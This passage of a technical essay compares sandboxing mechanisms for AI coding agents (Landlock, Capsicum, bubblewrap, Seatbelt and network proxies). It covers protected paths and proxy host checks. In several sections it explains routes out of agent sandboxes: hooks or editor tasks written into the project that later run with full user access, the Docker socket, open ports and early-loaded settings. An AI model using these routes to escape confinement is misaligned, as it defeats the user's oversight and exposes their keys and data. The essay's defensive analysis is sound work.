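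Sandlock passed all ten of its developers' tests for blocking and allowing the right actions, and python3, make, node and pytest ran in it unmodified. Wang and Zheng leave a wider study of compatibility for later. Sandlock's security depends on the kernel and the supervisor working correctly, and its memory limit can miss some kinds of growth. They recommend small virtual machines instead for running hostile code from many customers on one machine.

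Sandlock refuses to start on a kernel with a Landlock version below 6, instead of silently dropping restrictions.

### Landlock compared with Capsicum

Landlock uses descriptors to build its rules, but a command doesn't need a descriptor to use the access those rules grant. After restrict_self, the tests can still call open("/home/ana/app/tests/run.c"). The kernel looks up the path as usual, then checks the process's rules. In capability mode, the same call fails even if the process holds a descriptor for app.

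The difference also affects what a process can do with a directory it already has open. Suppose the launcher opens the payroll directory by mistake and the tests inherit the descriptor. Under Capsicum, the tests could open any file beneath payroll because the descriptor carries the authority, whereas Landlock would treat each open as a new request and deny it because no rule permits it. If the launcher had instead left a payroll file open, the tests could read it under either system.

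Landlock makes it harder than Capsicum does to give a running process access to something new. A Capsicum launcher can send a confined process a descriptor for another directory while it is running. With Landlock, the launcher can only send files it has already opened, because no process can add a directory to rules that are in force. The tests also cannot pass their permission for app to a helper, since the permission belongs to the process and its descendants. They can pass an open file, which resembles a Capsicum descriptor in that the kernel stores a few Landlock rights with it, including whether its holder may truncate the file.

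Capability mode blocks all global names except a few that its developers have judged safe, whereas Landlock restricts only the kinds of access that its developers have covered so far and the launcher declares. Landlock's version history therefore also records ambient authority that earlier sandboxes left in place.

Capsicum can't protect .git either, because a descriptor that lets the tests write throughout app also covers .git. Seatbelt's "deny" rule and bubblewrap's read-only mount both protect it.

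### The test job under Landlock and seccomp

With Landlock version 11 and the rules for the test job, a hostile package can't read the SSH key or payroll, or write to the startup file. It can still change anything in app, including .git, and send the source code to any server that accepts connections on port 443. Sandlock's supervisor would let it connect only to the registry.

If the launcher declares everything that version 11 can restrict, the command starts with processor time, memory, its inherited descriptors and the file actions that Landlock can't control. If the command knows the path to the payroll folder, it can check that the folder exists and change permissions there, but it can't read the files. It can open any file in the app folder if it knows the file's path.

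A grant can cover one file or one port, but it can't cover a folder and exclude part of it. It lasts as long as the process, and nobody outside can withdraw it without a supervisor. If Ana creates a repository next week, the command can't read or write files in it, but it can immediately read a new secret in app. New kernel features remain unrestricted until Landlock covers them and the launcher declares them.

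Since Landlock version 9, a launcher can stop the command from connecting to local services through UNIX sockets. It can't block connections to a local service on a permitted TCP port, because Landlock doesn't distinguish Ana's machine from any other. Git may also act for the command later by running a script that the tests wrote into .git.

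## Linux bubblewrap: a private view of the file system

Bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that starts a command with its own view of files, processes and network connections. Claude Code and Codex both use it for their Linux sandboxes. Bubblewrap changes which file, if any, a path leads to, whereas Landlock leaves the file system as it is and checks each request against rules.

Debian's *Bubblewrap*, the introduction that comes with the tool, describes bubblewrap as a way to build sandboxes rather than a finished sandbox. The protection depends entirely on the arguments the calling program passes, so two agents that both use bubblewrap can confine commands very differently.

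### Four namespaces

A Linux namespace gives a group of processes a private version of something that programs normally share. Bubblewrap always creates a mount namespace and can create several other kinds. The test job needs four:

- A mount namespace has its own record of which folder or disk appears at each path.
- A process namespace has its own process IDs, so the command can't see or stop Ana's other programs.
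- A new network namespace has only a loopback interface, which lets programs inside it connect to each other and to nothing else.
- A user namespace has its own root account, whose powers apply only inside it.

Bubblewrap needs the user namespace to get root's powers, which a process must have to mount file systems. It uses those powers to set up the command's view of the file system, then gives them up before it starts the command. When the command opens a file on the disk, the kernel still applies the permissions of Ana's account.

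### The test job, mount by mount

This command, simplified from the arguments that OpenAI's code generates for Codex, would run Ana's tests:

```text
bwrap
  --ro-bind / /                                     whole disk, read-only
  --dev /dev                                        a few standard devices
  --bind /home/ana/app /home/ana/app                project, writable
  --ro-bind /home/ana/app/.git /home/ana/app/.git   read-only again
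  --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net        new namespaces
  --proc /proc                                      fresh process list
  --new-session --die-with-parent
  make test
```

A bind mount makes an existing file or folder appear at a chosen path without copying it. In each pair of paths, the first is the location on Ana's machine and the second is where the command finds it. The two paths are the same here, so tools find everything in its usual place.

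The first mount makes the whole disk visible to the command, but read-only. The kernel attaches this restriction to the mount, so Ana's own terminal can still write to the same files. A read-only mount also stops the command from changing the permissions on payroll, which Landlock can't prevent. A later mount makes the project folder writable, and another on top of it keeps .git read-only. Codex protects its settings folder, .codex, in the same way, because programs outside the sandbox use the contents of these folders without checking them.

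Programs read the list of running processes from /proc, a folder whose contents the kernel generates. The first mount includes the machine's existing /proc, which lists all of Ana's programs, so bubblewrap mounts a new /proc that lists only the processes in the sandbox.

The empty network namespace cuts the command off from the registry, so the agents relay permitted traffic to a sandbox proxy outside the namespace. The tests can start a server and connect to it, but they can't connect directly to a database that Ana is already running on the same machine. Claude Code has a setting that opens local ports to sandboxed commands on macOS, but it has no effect on Linux. There, Anthropic tells users to run a command that needs those ports outside the sandbox, where it has all of Ana's access.

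The `--new-session` option disconnects the command from Ana's terminal. Without it or an equivalent seccomp rule, a command could feed text to the terminal as if Ana had typed it. The other option on that line ends the command if the agent exits.

### Order and specificity

Bubblewrap applies its file system options in the order given, according to Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual page. A later mount covers whatever was at that path before. If an agent mounted .git first and app second, the writable app mount would cover the read-only .git mount, and the tests could change .git.

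Codex avoids this mistake by sorting its rules so that broader paths come first. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) gives an example in which /repo is writable, /repo/a is hidden and /repo/a/b is writable:

| Order | Mount | What the command finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | /repo, writable | Everything in /repo, which it can change |
| 2 | An empty folder over /repo/a | Nothing in /repo/a |
| 3 | /repo/a/b, writable | Only b in /repo/a |

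The third mount works because bubblewrap takes b from the original file system, where nothing covers it. An earlier version of the code hid folders last, so the empty folder over /repo/a would also have hidden b. If two Codex rules name the same path, "deny" takes precedence over "write", and "write" over "read".

Landlock can't express this policy, but Seatbelt can, with three rules in the same order.

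This method hides a folder's contents but not its name. A listing of `/repo` still shows `a`, because the mount needs a place to attach. Bubblewrap can't put an empty file over a folder, so Codex covers folders with an empty folder and files with an empty file.

### What a mount cannot say

A mount applies to one existing file or folder, but a policy may refer to files that don't exist yet, or to every file whose name matches a pattern. The agent therefore has to translate the policy into a list of mounts before the command starts.

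Suppose Ana's project has no .codex folder. Codex has no folder to make read-only, but without another safeguard, the tests could create one and put settings in it. Codex therefore mounts /dev/null, a device that is always empty, at the first missing part of the path. The tests can't create a folder there because the name is already taken.

Claude Code puts an empty read-only file there as a placeholder and removes it after the command. If something kills the session first, the placeholder stays in Ana's project, and later sessions make it read-only again. When Ana then answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code may be unable to save her choice. Anthropic recommends deleting the leftover files by hand.

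A file called HEAD at the top of the project, or a folder called objects or refs, could make Git treat the project as a different kind of repository. Claude Code's sandbox deletes these if they appear while a command is running. This is weaker than a mount because they exist until the sandbox removes them.

Missing folders also cause trouble when the user wants to allow writes. Codex originally stopped with an error if a folder on its writable list didn't exist. In March, OpenAI (2026) made Codex skip missing folders instead, because people share settings between machines. A build that expects to create its cache in a skipped folder will fail.

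If Ana's Codex profile denies the pattern `**/*.env`, Codex has to search the project for matching files, including hidden ones, and it covers each with an empty file. If its search tool fails, Codex does not start the sandbox. This is the right choice because the secrets would otherwise be exposed without warning.

Suppose Ana starts a long test run and then saves staging.env in the project. The file wasn't there when Codex searched, so the running tests can read it. Codex will find and cover it before the next command. A matching file that the tests create is less of a concern, because its contents came from the tests.

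On macOS, Codex turns the same pattern into a Seatbelt rule. The kernel checks this rule at each access, so the rule covers staging.env as soon as the file exists. Seatbelt is clearly better here, though neither system would protect the file if Ana had named it staging.txt.

Symbolic links need separate treatment because a link and the file it leads to are different objects. Three cases have needed special handling:

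- A protected path may be a link inside the writable project. Protecting only the folder it leads to would leave the tests free to replace the link, so Codex mounts /dev/null over the link itself.
- Ana may open her project through a link to another disk. Bubblewrap needs the real location for the mount, but the tools use the link's path. Codex once replaced the link with the real path too early, and OpenAI traced failed commands and edits to this.
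- A link may appear at the path of a protected settings file during a Claude Code session. The sandbox then also protects the file it leads to, but only from the next command.

### Starting from an empty file system

These problems don't affect payroll or the SSH key if the agent never mounts them. Bubblewrap starts with an empty file system held in memory, and the command sees the whole disk only because the agents' first mount adds it. An agent could add just what the test job needs:

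```text
bwrap
  --ro-bind /usr /usr                               compilers and libraries
  --symlink usr/bin /bin
  --symlink usr/lib /lib
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64
  --ro-bind /etc/ssl /etc/ssl                       certificates
  --dev /dev
  --tmpfs /tmp                                      empty temporary folder
  --bind /home/ana/app /home/ana/app
  --ro-bind /home/ana/app/.git /home/ana/app/.git
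  --unshare-all --unshare-user --disable-userns
  --proc /proc
  --clearenv --setenv PATH /usr/bin
  --new-session --die-with-parent
  make test
```

Inside this sandbox, /home/ana contains only app. If a hostile package finds the path to payroll in a log file and tries to open that path, the kernel reports that no such file exists. Following a symbolic link from app to payroll fails in the same way. Mounts can't hide environment variables, which often hold passwords, so the `--clearenv` option removes Ana's from the sandbox.

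This comes close to capability confinement. The launcher has chosen every file the command can reach, and it didn't have to think of the ones to hide. Capsicum takes shared names away from a process, while bubblewrap replaces them with private ones:

| Names | Under Capsicum | Under bubblewrap with these options |
|---|---|---|
| File paths | Work only beneath a directory the process holds | Lead only to what the launcher has mounted |
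| Process IDs | Replaced by descriptors for child processes | Refer only to processes in the sandbox |
| Network addresses | Unusable without a helper | Reach only servers inside the sandbox |
| Names of shared memory | Unusable | Refer to a private set |

The last row depends on an IPC namespace, which `--unshare-all` creates. The bubblewrap arguments in OpenAI's code from early 2026 don't create one, so Codex commands and Ana's other programs could still share some kinds of memory by name.

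Private names have a large practical advantage over Capsicum's approach. A compiler can still open /usr/include/stdio.h without being rewritten.

Bubblewrap still differs from capabilities in some ways. Every process in the sandbox has the same view, so the test runner can't give the compiler one source file and withhold the rest. Hardy's compiler could still overwrite the billing file if the launcher had mounted it writable. Bubblewrap also has no option for adding a mount to a running sandbox.

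OpenAI (2026) added support for a view like this to Codex in February. Until then, Codex had rejected policies that restricted reading on Linux. Codex now starts from an empty file system and mounts the folders the profile allows. If the profile includes the standard tools, Codex adds /usr, /etc and a few other system folders.

Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* (2026), a guide for Codex users, warns that in April Codex could still read almost anything on the computer, however users configured it. One possible cause is a leftover `sandbox_mode` setting, which overrides profiles. Ana should check her setup by having a sandboxed command try to open a file that should be missing inside the sandbox.

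### Why agents start from the whole disk

An agent's vendor doesn't know which files a project's tools will need. Ana's compiler may be in /usr, but many language installers put compilers in hidden folders in the home directory, where package managers also keep their caches. OpenAI limited its standard list to system folders so that turning it on would not expose personal data. The list therefore leaves out any tools Ana installed in her home directory.

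If a tool is missing, the tests fail, and the agent may propose rerunning them outside the sandbox with all of Ana's access. Showing the whole disk avoids most of these failures but exposes the SSH key.

There is a useful middle course. Docs.rs' *ai-jail* describes a separate program that runs agents in bubblewrap and offers a "private home" mode. It gives the command an empty home folder and then adds the project. In the first bubblewrap command, this would take one extra line between the whole disk and the project:

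```text
  --ro-bind / /
  --tmpfs /home/ana
  --bind /home/ana/app /home/ana/app
```

The extra line hides the SSH key, the startup file, payroll and anything else Ana later saves in her home folder outside app. Tools elsewhere on the disk keep working, but each tool in the home folder needs its own mount. For the test job, this looks like a better default than exposing the whole disk, though it doesn't hide private files on other drives.

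Caches are also difficult because builds write to them as well as read them. A hostile package that could change a shared cache might affect Ana's later builds. Bubblewrap's `--tmp-overlay` option makes a folder look writable but keeps the changes in memory and discards them when the sandbox closes. Seatbelt and Landlock can't do this because they can only allow or refuse an operation. But with the overlay, the next run has to download any new packages again.

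### The dispute over user namespaces

User namespaces let Ana build a sandbox without the root password, but they also give attackers more kernel code to exploit. *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* (Loutfi, 2023) cites a Google report in which 44% of the exploits needed a user namespace.

Several Linux distributions have a switch that turns the feature off for ordinary users, but using it breaks too many applications for everyday use. Ubuntu instead uses AppArmor, a kernel security module, to allow or block the feature for each program. This restriction was optional when Ubuntu 23.10 was released and became the default in 24.04.

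Garcia, in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, explained why Ubuntu planned no exemption for bubblewrap. Bubblewrap can start any program in a new user namespace, so a hostile program could use it to get around the restriction. The reasoning is sound, but the restriction also disabled a tool that people use to contain hostile programs.

Ubuntu has since produced an AppArmor profile for bubblewrap. According to OpenAI, version 25.04 includes it, but users of 24.04 have to load it themselves. Anthropic gives its users a similar profile and says that it applies only to bubblewrap, not to the commands inside the sandbox. This narrow exemption largely answers Garcia's objection. Bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option also prevents commands in the sandbox from creating further user namespaces, although a browser that the tests start may then be unable to set up its own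 sandbox.

Ubuntu's exemption applies to the path /usr/bin/bwrap. When Codex 0.115 began using its own copy of bubblewrap, the sandbox failed on some Ubuntu machines because the copy was in a different place. Codex now prefers an installed copy. It ignores any copy in the working directory, presumably so that a project can't supply a fake one.

OpenAI tells users how to turn off Ubuntu's restriction for the whole machine if the profile doesn't solve the problem. That would get the agent's sandbox working but expose more of the kernel to every other program Ana runs. Security researchers have found ways around the restriction, and Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes it as imperfect but better than nothing. Ubuntu also plans to tighten the restriction, which could break agents' sandboxes again.

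Bubblewrap can work without user namespaces if an administrator installs it to run with root privileges, as some older distributions did. A bug in bubblewrap could then give an attacker control of the machine.

### The weaker mode inside containers

Many developers run the whole agent in a container, which already uses namespaces. An ordinary container often prevents bubblewrap from mounting a new /proc, and Claude Code's sandboxed commands then fail. Setting `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` gives the commands the container's existing /proc instead, which lets them see information about other processes in the container, possibly including the agent. Anthropic says this setting considerably weakens the sandbox and recommends it only if the container already provides enough isolation.

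Codex can also run without a new /proc, and it automatically retries this way when the container blocks the mount (OpenAI, 2026). This is more convenient than Claude Code's setting, but the user may not realize the sandbox is now weaker.

### The test job under bubblewrap

The agents' usual first mount lets a command read almost the whole disk before Ana grants anything more. With the minimal view, a command starts with the system's tools, processor time, memory and any files the agent left open. As under Seatbelt, the launcher has to close any open files that the command shouldn't have.

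If the whole disk is visible, a command given the path to payroll can read payroll but not change it. In the minimal view, that path doesn't work. In both views, the command can open anything in app by name unless the agent has covered it.

A grant can cover a single file or a folder with parts left out, and it can be read-only. It lasts until the sandboxed processes end, and nobody can withdraw it sooner without stopping them, unless it passes through a helper such as the sandbox proxy.

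If Ana creates a repository next week, it will be readable but not writable under the usual mounts, and it won't appear in the minimal view. A new secret in app will be readable under both, at least until the next command, even if a pattern covers it.

The network namespace separates the command from the servers on Ana's machine, so fewer of her programs can act for it than on a Mac. But a read-only mount doesn't block connections to local services through UNIX sockets. Debian warns that a command may gain more access through anything mounted in the sandbox, such as the socket of D-Bus, a message service for Linux programs. The minimal view leaves out most such sockets, and Claude Code can block them with an optional seccomp filter. Without that filter, a command on WSL2 can have Windows start a program outside the sandbox.

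## Programs outside the sandbox that trust files the agent writes

A sandbox can enforce every rule in its policy and still let a command affect programs outside it. Suppose a hostile package in the test job adds a task to the settings folder that Ana's editor keeps inside app. The sandbox permits writes in app, so the kernel allows the change. When Ana next opens the project, her editor runs the task with all of her access. The task can read the SSH key and payroll even if the sandbox hid both from the package.

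This breaks no rule, because the package wrote only inside app and the editor never ran in the sandbox. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*, the company Pillar Security reported this kind of fault in several leading coding agents in July 2026. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, stresses that the agent itself never left the sandbox.

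The editor is a confused deputy because it uses Ana's authority on behalf of whoever wrote the file. An editor task can do anything Ana can, so the editor can do more harm than Hardy's compiler, which could only write its output to the wrong place.

Git, the shell and the agent program can all become deputies in the same way. Their designers mostly assumed that anyone able to change a user's settings already had that user's access. Git, for example, can run scripts called hooks before or after an operation such as a commit. Cloning a repository doesn't copy its hooks, so a stranger's hooks don't normally arrive with the stranger's code. But Git trusts the hooks it finds in the local .git folder, which normally come from the owner. A sandboxed command breaks the designers' assumption because it writes under Ana's account but may be following a stranger's instructions.

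### The files Claude Code protects

Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to certain files inside folders that are otherwise writable. Anthropic calls these protected paths and explains that a command able to edit them could grant itself permissions, or add a hook or MCP server that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox. (Claude Code's own hooks are separate from Git's.) The list has four groups:

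| Location | Protected files | Program that would act on them |
|---|---|---|
| The working directory and the folders above it | Claude Code's settings, skills, agents, commands, hooks and scheduled tasks, and .mcp.json | Claude Code |
| The working directory only | Shell startup files, .gitconfig, the editor folders .vscode and .idea, and the hooks and config in .git | The shell, editors and Git |
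| The top of the working directory | HEAD, objects and refs, and in some cases config and hooks | Git |
| ~/.claude in the home folder | Most of its contents, including stored credentials, and the separate file ~/.claude.json | Claude Code, in every project |

The third group stops a command from turning Ana's project into a bare repository, which has no .git folder and keeps its settings and hooks at the top level. The rules for .git don't cover those top-level files.

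Users can't exempt any of these paths, even with a rule that allows writes to the folder. The only way to remove the protection is to turn off file isolation altogether. This is strict, but it prevents a careless setting from making one of these files writable.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, recommends an even broader rule under which an agent cannot change any agent configuration file, wherever it is, even if the user approves the change. Users would have to edit these files by hand. The rule also covers plain instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, because their text can influence the agent in every later session.

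Anthropic recognizes the same danger and expects checks on what an agent loads at startup to become more common. It doesn't mention a project's CLAUDE.md in its four groups, probably because developers often want the agent to update that file. A classifier that reads the file is a weaker defense than a kernel rule, but blocking every change would also block the useful ones.

### How much of .git to close

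Codex makes the .git, .agents and .codex folders read-only in a writable project. According to OpenAI, this applies to everything inside them. These rules are simpler than Claude Code's list, but they interfere more with Git, because a commit has to write new data into .git and update the record of the current branch.

| Agent | What sandboxed commands can't change | What happens to a commit |
|---|---|---|
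| Claude Code | Hooks and config in .git | It works inside the sandbox |
| Codex | Everything in .git | It fails, and Codex has to ask for permission |
| Zed | All of Git's own data, including data for linked worktrees | It has to run outside the sandbox |

When OpenAI first made .git read-only on macOS, it accepted that commits would fail. Zed says it protects .git because hooks run outside the sandbox. According to Zed's settings, users can't give a sandboxed command write access to Git's data, even by approving writes everywhere else.

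Blocking writes to all of .git protects the project's history and will also cover any new file there that Git starts trusting. But routine commits must then run outside the sandbox, where they and any hooks they trigger have all of Ana's access. Zed lets a user approve such a command either once, for the rest of the conversation, or permanently. NVIDIA argues against remembering approvals, because one legitimate approval can make later abuse possible. For everyday work, Claude Code's narrower rule seems the better compromise, although it leaves the history open to damage.

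A linked worktree is an extra working folder that shares a repository's .git directory. When Claude Code runs in one, its sandbox lets commands write to the shared .git directory, even though it lies outside the working directory. Commands still can't change the hooks and config there.

The narrower rule still blocks some ordinary Git operations. If another branch has a different version of `.claude/skills`, the agent can't switch to it because Git would have to replace protected files. A merge can fail for the same reason. Commands that change the repository's settings, such as `git remote add`, fail because they write to the protected config file.

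Ana can then approve a retry outside the sandbox or run the Git command in her own terminal. Either way, Git installs the new version of the protected files, so she should first check what the other branch contains.

### A deny list inside an allow list

All three products use an allow list to make the project writable and a deny list to block writes to parts of it. To leave no gaps, whoever writes the deny list has to know every program that might treat a file in a project as an instruction.

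A second list in Claude Code gives an idea of how many there are. It applies to the agent's built-in file tools, and Anthropic includes these kinds of files, among others:

- settings for package managers such as npm, Yarn and Bun
- settings for build tools such as Bazel, Gradle and Maven
- instructions for hook managers, which let a project keep its Git hooks in ordinary files
- .devcontainer, which describes a container for an editor to build

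When the agent tries to edit one of these files with its own tools, the permission mode determines who reviews the change, and an ordinary allow rule can't pre-approve it. Most of these files aren't in the sandbox's four groups. The difference is probably deliberate. A prompt takes Ana a few seconds, while a kernel rule with no exceptions could break an installation that legitimately needs to update its settings. Still, a shell command may be able to make a change that would need review if the agent made it with its file tools. Users whose builds don't need to change these files can add them to the sandbox's list of denied writes.

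Codex users can extend the protection too. An example profile from OpenAI makes .devcontainer read-only, which the default policy doesn't do.

These lists have to grow as tools change. OpenAI made .codex read-only in preparation for letting projects carry their own Codex settings, according to its note on the change. Adding the protection first was the right order, but OpenAI could do so because it controlled both the feature and the sandbox. The maker of an editor or build tool has no particular reason to tell an agent's vendor about a new settings file.

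A project may contain other repositories in its subfolders, and these can hold protected files too. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a package that can confine the whole Claude Code process, blocks writes to several protected paths by default. On macOS the kernel checks each write, so the rules cover repositories created during the session. On Linux the runtime does a shallow search at launch to build its list of mounts. Anthropic says this list misses anything the session creates or clones later, and recommends reviewing the writable folders after an unattended run.

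Some files can't go on the list because changing them is the agent's job. Docker's *Workspace trust* notes that an agent can alter source code, build files such as Makefile, and the configuration of continuous integration, a service that builds and tests a project after each change. If the agent edits Makefile and Ana then runs make in her own terminal, make carries out the agent's instructions with her access.

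Docker's product runs the agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. This is a stronger boundary than the ones in the previous sections, but the agent's changes appear in Ana's real project folder immediately, so the fault remains. Docker advises treating the changes like a pull request (a proposed change) from an untrusted contributor. This is good advice, but Git's usual comparison of changes leaves out the contents of .git and any files Git is set to ignore, so Ana could read every line of it and miss a new hook.

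A continuous integration service runs the agent's files on another machine, where a sandbox on Ana's computer has no effect. That machine often holds passwords for publishing the software. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier tries to block commits and pushes that would leak secrets when the service runs them. It checks pushes to every branch, whether or not they would start a build. Unlike a kernel rule, this protection depends on a model's judgment, but no kernel rule on Ana's machine could do the same job.

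### Settings read before the user agrees

A project may also contain a hostile file before the agent starts. In May 2026 Anthropic described three vulnerabilities in Claude Code, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, that let code run before the user had agreed to anything.

Claude Code shows a prompt asking whether the user trusts a folder, but at startup it used to read the project's settings first. Those settings could define a hook. In the most direct of three similar cases, a developer who downloaded a repository to review it would have run the author's hook before seeing the prompt.

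The design fault was that Claude Code read the project's settings, or ran things they defined, before the user accepted the prompt. Anthropic fixed all three by making it wait until the user accepts. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

The repair solves the problem for a newly downloaded project if the user takes the prompt seriously. It can't replace the protected paths, because Ana can only judge the folder as it is when she answers. If a sandboxed command could write a new settings file there an hour later, she would already have trusted the folder.

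### The Docker socket

A background service can also be a confused deputy, and it may act immediately instead of waiting for Ana to open something. Docker is the most important example on developers' machines. Its command-line tool mostly sends requests through a UNIX socket, usually /var/run/docker.sock, to a service that normally runs as root.

A program can ask the service to start a container with folders from the host available inside it. The service does this with its own authority and doesn't check whether the program could have opened those folders itself, so the program can bypass the sandbox's file rules. Anthropic warns that allowing access to the service's socket "effectively grants access to the host system".

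This is the same fault as the editor's, except that the agent sends a request instead of writing a file. One harmless-looking socket entry in the sandbox policy gives the agent access to everything the service behind it will do for a caller. Codex's optional network proxy blocks UNIX sockets unless the user lists them, and the setting that allows them all has "dangerously" in its name. Claude Code also lets users allow individual sockets.

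Capsicum would help prevent accidental exposure. A test runner in capability mode can't connect to the socket by its path, and it wouldn't inherit a connection by mistake if the launcher closed unneeded descriptors. But if Ana's tests need Docker, passing them a connection gives them the service's full power. Capsicum's rights can limit reading and writing on that connection, but they can't distinguish a request for a harmless container from a request for one that exposes the SSH key.

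A helper in front of the Docker service could fix this by accepting only containers with access to app, much as a Casper channel can limit connections to one registry. Alternatively, the agent could use a separate Docker service that has less access. The virtual machine in Docker's agent product has its own Docker service, which the tests can use without it controlling Ana's machine.

### Would capabilities prevent this?

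Capsicum wouldn't prevent this attack in the test job as described so far. The test runner's descriptor for the app directory allows writing anywhere inside it, so the hostile package could write the same editor task. Seatbelt and bubblewrap can at least block writes to the editor's folder.

Descriptors for smaller folders would help. Running tests usually produces results and compiled files, and doesn't require changing the source. The launcher could give the test runner two descriptors:

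```text
app         find, read, run
app/build   find, read, write, create, delete
```

A file opened through the first descriptor would be read-only, even if it was in build, so the test runner would have to use the second descriptor to write there. This allow list has no exceptions to maintain, so if an editor later began using a new settings file, that file would be protected from the start, unless the editor looked for it in build.

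Operating-system sandboxes can enforce this without capabilities. Bubblewrap can mount `app` read-only and then mount `build` writable on top, and Landlock can express the same policy with two rules. The agents make the whole project writable because they use one policy for many kinds of command. A package manager may need to update a lock file (a record of exact package versions), and some tools write caches next to the source. Those commands would need wider grants, and somebody would have to decide what each command may write.

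Narrow grants also can't protect Ana from files she means to run. The agent has to edit the source at some point, and she may start the compiled program in build. Narrow grants do reduce the number of files that take effect without her intending it.

Only changes to the programs outside the sandbox can fully fix this problem. They could stop treating project files as instructions, or at least ask the user for approval again whenever such a file changes. They could also run the instructions with only the project's authority. Ana's editor would then start a task the way the Capsicum launcher starts the tests, with access only to app and the compilers, so a hostile task would gain no access that the package didn't already have.

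Capabilities make the second repair easier to express, but programmers don't have to adopt it. An editor that held a handle to Ana's home folder could still pass that handle to every task. Unless the programmer specifies otherwise, a task gets all of Ana's access on ordinary Unix and none of it in a capability system.

The closest current advice is NVIDIA's recommendation to sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, including hooks and the scripts that launch MCP servers, under a separate user account if possible. Anthropic's runtime can do this for Claude Code. A hook in the project would then run under the same restrictions as the test command.

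However, the runtime has to let Claude Code write to its own settings folder. Anthropic warns that a confined session could leave a hook there that runs without a sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code normally. The user has to close the paths that the runtime leaves open. Anthropic also says to install the runtime outside every folder the session can write to, presumably because a session that could replace the sandbox program could remove the limits on later sessions.

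Another drawback of a single boundary around the editor is that every program inside it shares the same access. If Ana pushes her work from the editor, Git may need her SSH key, and a hostile hook could use the key too. Giving the key to Git but not to the hook requires a separate grant for each program. Git would have to start its hooks with less access than it has itself, and editors would have to do the same for tasks and language servers. Some existing hooks would stop working until Ana granted them more access. For example, a hook that signs her commits would need the signing key or a helper that signs for it.

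## Network proxies and stand-in credentials

The test job needs to reach one website, the package registry, but none of the kernel mechanisms described so far can permit only that. Landlock can limit connections to one port but not to one machine. Seatbelt can limit them to Ana's own machine, and an empty network namespace blocks them all. The agents therefore block all direct connections and send traffic through a sandbox proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows or refuses each connection by hostname.

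### Why the kernel can't filter by website

A program connecting to registry.example looks up the name and gets a numeric address, such as 203.0.113.7. It then sends the kernel a connection request that contains the address and a port but not the name.

Filtering by IP address would be a poor substitute for filtering by domain name. Large sites use many addresses and change them often, and hosting companies serve thousands of unrelated sites from the same ones. A rule that permitted the registry's current addresses might stop working when they change, and it might also allow connections to other sites at those addresses.

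viyatb-oai, in *fix*, a note on a change to Codex's Mac sandbox, describes a case where this matters. Some tools contact a name server directly to look up a name, and Codex's Seatbelt rules blocked them because they ignored the proxy. Codex now permits traffic to port 53, which name servers use, if the user has turned on the setting `allow_local_binding`. The rule specifies a port and no machine, so it opens a narrow route out that the list of hosts doesn't control.

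### One package download

Suppose Ana has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and allowed registry.example. A download then works as follows:

1. Claude Code runs the proxy on Ana's machine and puts its address in the command's environment, in variables such as HTTPS_PROXY.
2. The package client reads the variable and connects to the proxy instead of the registry. On Linux, a relay called socat carries the connection out of the network namespace. On a Mac, the Seatbelt profile permits it.
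3. The client sends the proxy a short request in plain text, which begins `CONNECT registry.example:443`.
4. The proxy compares the hostname with Ana's denied and allowed hosts.
5. The proxy looks up the address and refuses the connection if the name leads back to Ana's machine.
6. The proxy connects to the registry. The client and the registry then set up TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, and the proxy copies the encrypted bytes in both directions.

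The proxy environment variables only give the client the proxy's address. Isolation comes from the lack of a direct network route, so a hostile package that ignores the variables can't connect to anything outside the sandbox.

A network proxy suits ordinary tools much better than Capsicum's Casper services do. Many companies already require proxies, so curl, npm and Git support them and need no changes. Plain ssh does not use one by default, so it fails. According to Anthropic, only TCP traffic can leave Claude Code's sandbox, which rules out ping and the newer web protocol HTTP/3. An allowlist entry for a host also permits every port on it unless the user specifies one.

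### Hosts that aren't on the list

Claude Code's list of allowed hosts starts empty. When a command tries to reach a host that isn't on it, the permission mode determines what happens:

| Permission mode | Connection to an unlisted host |
|---|---|
| Manual or acceptEdits | Claude Code prompts the user |
| auto | The proxy refuses it, unless an approved list for this command includes the host |
| dontAsk | The proxy refuses it |
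| bypassPermissions | The proxy allows it |

In bypassPermissions mode, the sandbox blocks only the hosts that Ana has explicitly denied. Commands can read her SSH key by default, so this mode removes the main barrier to sending the key off her machine. Anthropic's `strictAllowlist` setting blocks unlisted hosts in every mode, and anyone who runs Claude Code without prompts should turn it on.

If Ana answers a prompt with "Yes", the host stays open for the session. If she picks "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a permission rule that covers both its WebFetch tool and sandboxed commands. If Ana writes a WebFetch rule herself so that the agent can read a documentation site, that rule also lets every sandboxed command send data there.

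A project's own settings can add hosts to Ana's list unless she or an administrator has locked it. A repository she downloads could therefore allow connections to hosts she didn't choose.

If Ana turns on Codex's network access and its optional proxy, commands can't reach any outside host until she allows one. A "deny" rule always overrides an "allow" rule. Administrators can set both kinds centrally, and OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a setting that restricts commands to the hosts the administrator has allowed.

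Under the policy that OpenAI (2026) describes for its own staff, Codex can reach expected hosts, can't reach blocked ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The published example has a "deny" rule for Pastebin, a site for sharing text. Without that rule, Pastebin would still need approval, but someone could grant it in a hurry.

### Names that lead back to the local machine

A domain's owner chooses the address its name resolves to, and could point an allowed name at Ana's own machine. A sandboxed command can't normally reach the services running there, but the proxy can because it runs outside the sandbox. A proxy that checked only the name would be a confused deputy, using its own network access to connect the command to a local database or debugger.

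Both products therefore check the address as well as the name:

| Where the allowed name leads | Claude Code | Codex, with its proxy on |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's own machine | Refused | Refused |
| A link-local address, such as the one where cloud machines fetch credentials | Refused | Refused |
| A private company network | Allowed | Refused |
| Nowhere, because the lookup fails | No connection | Refused |

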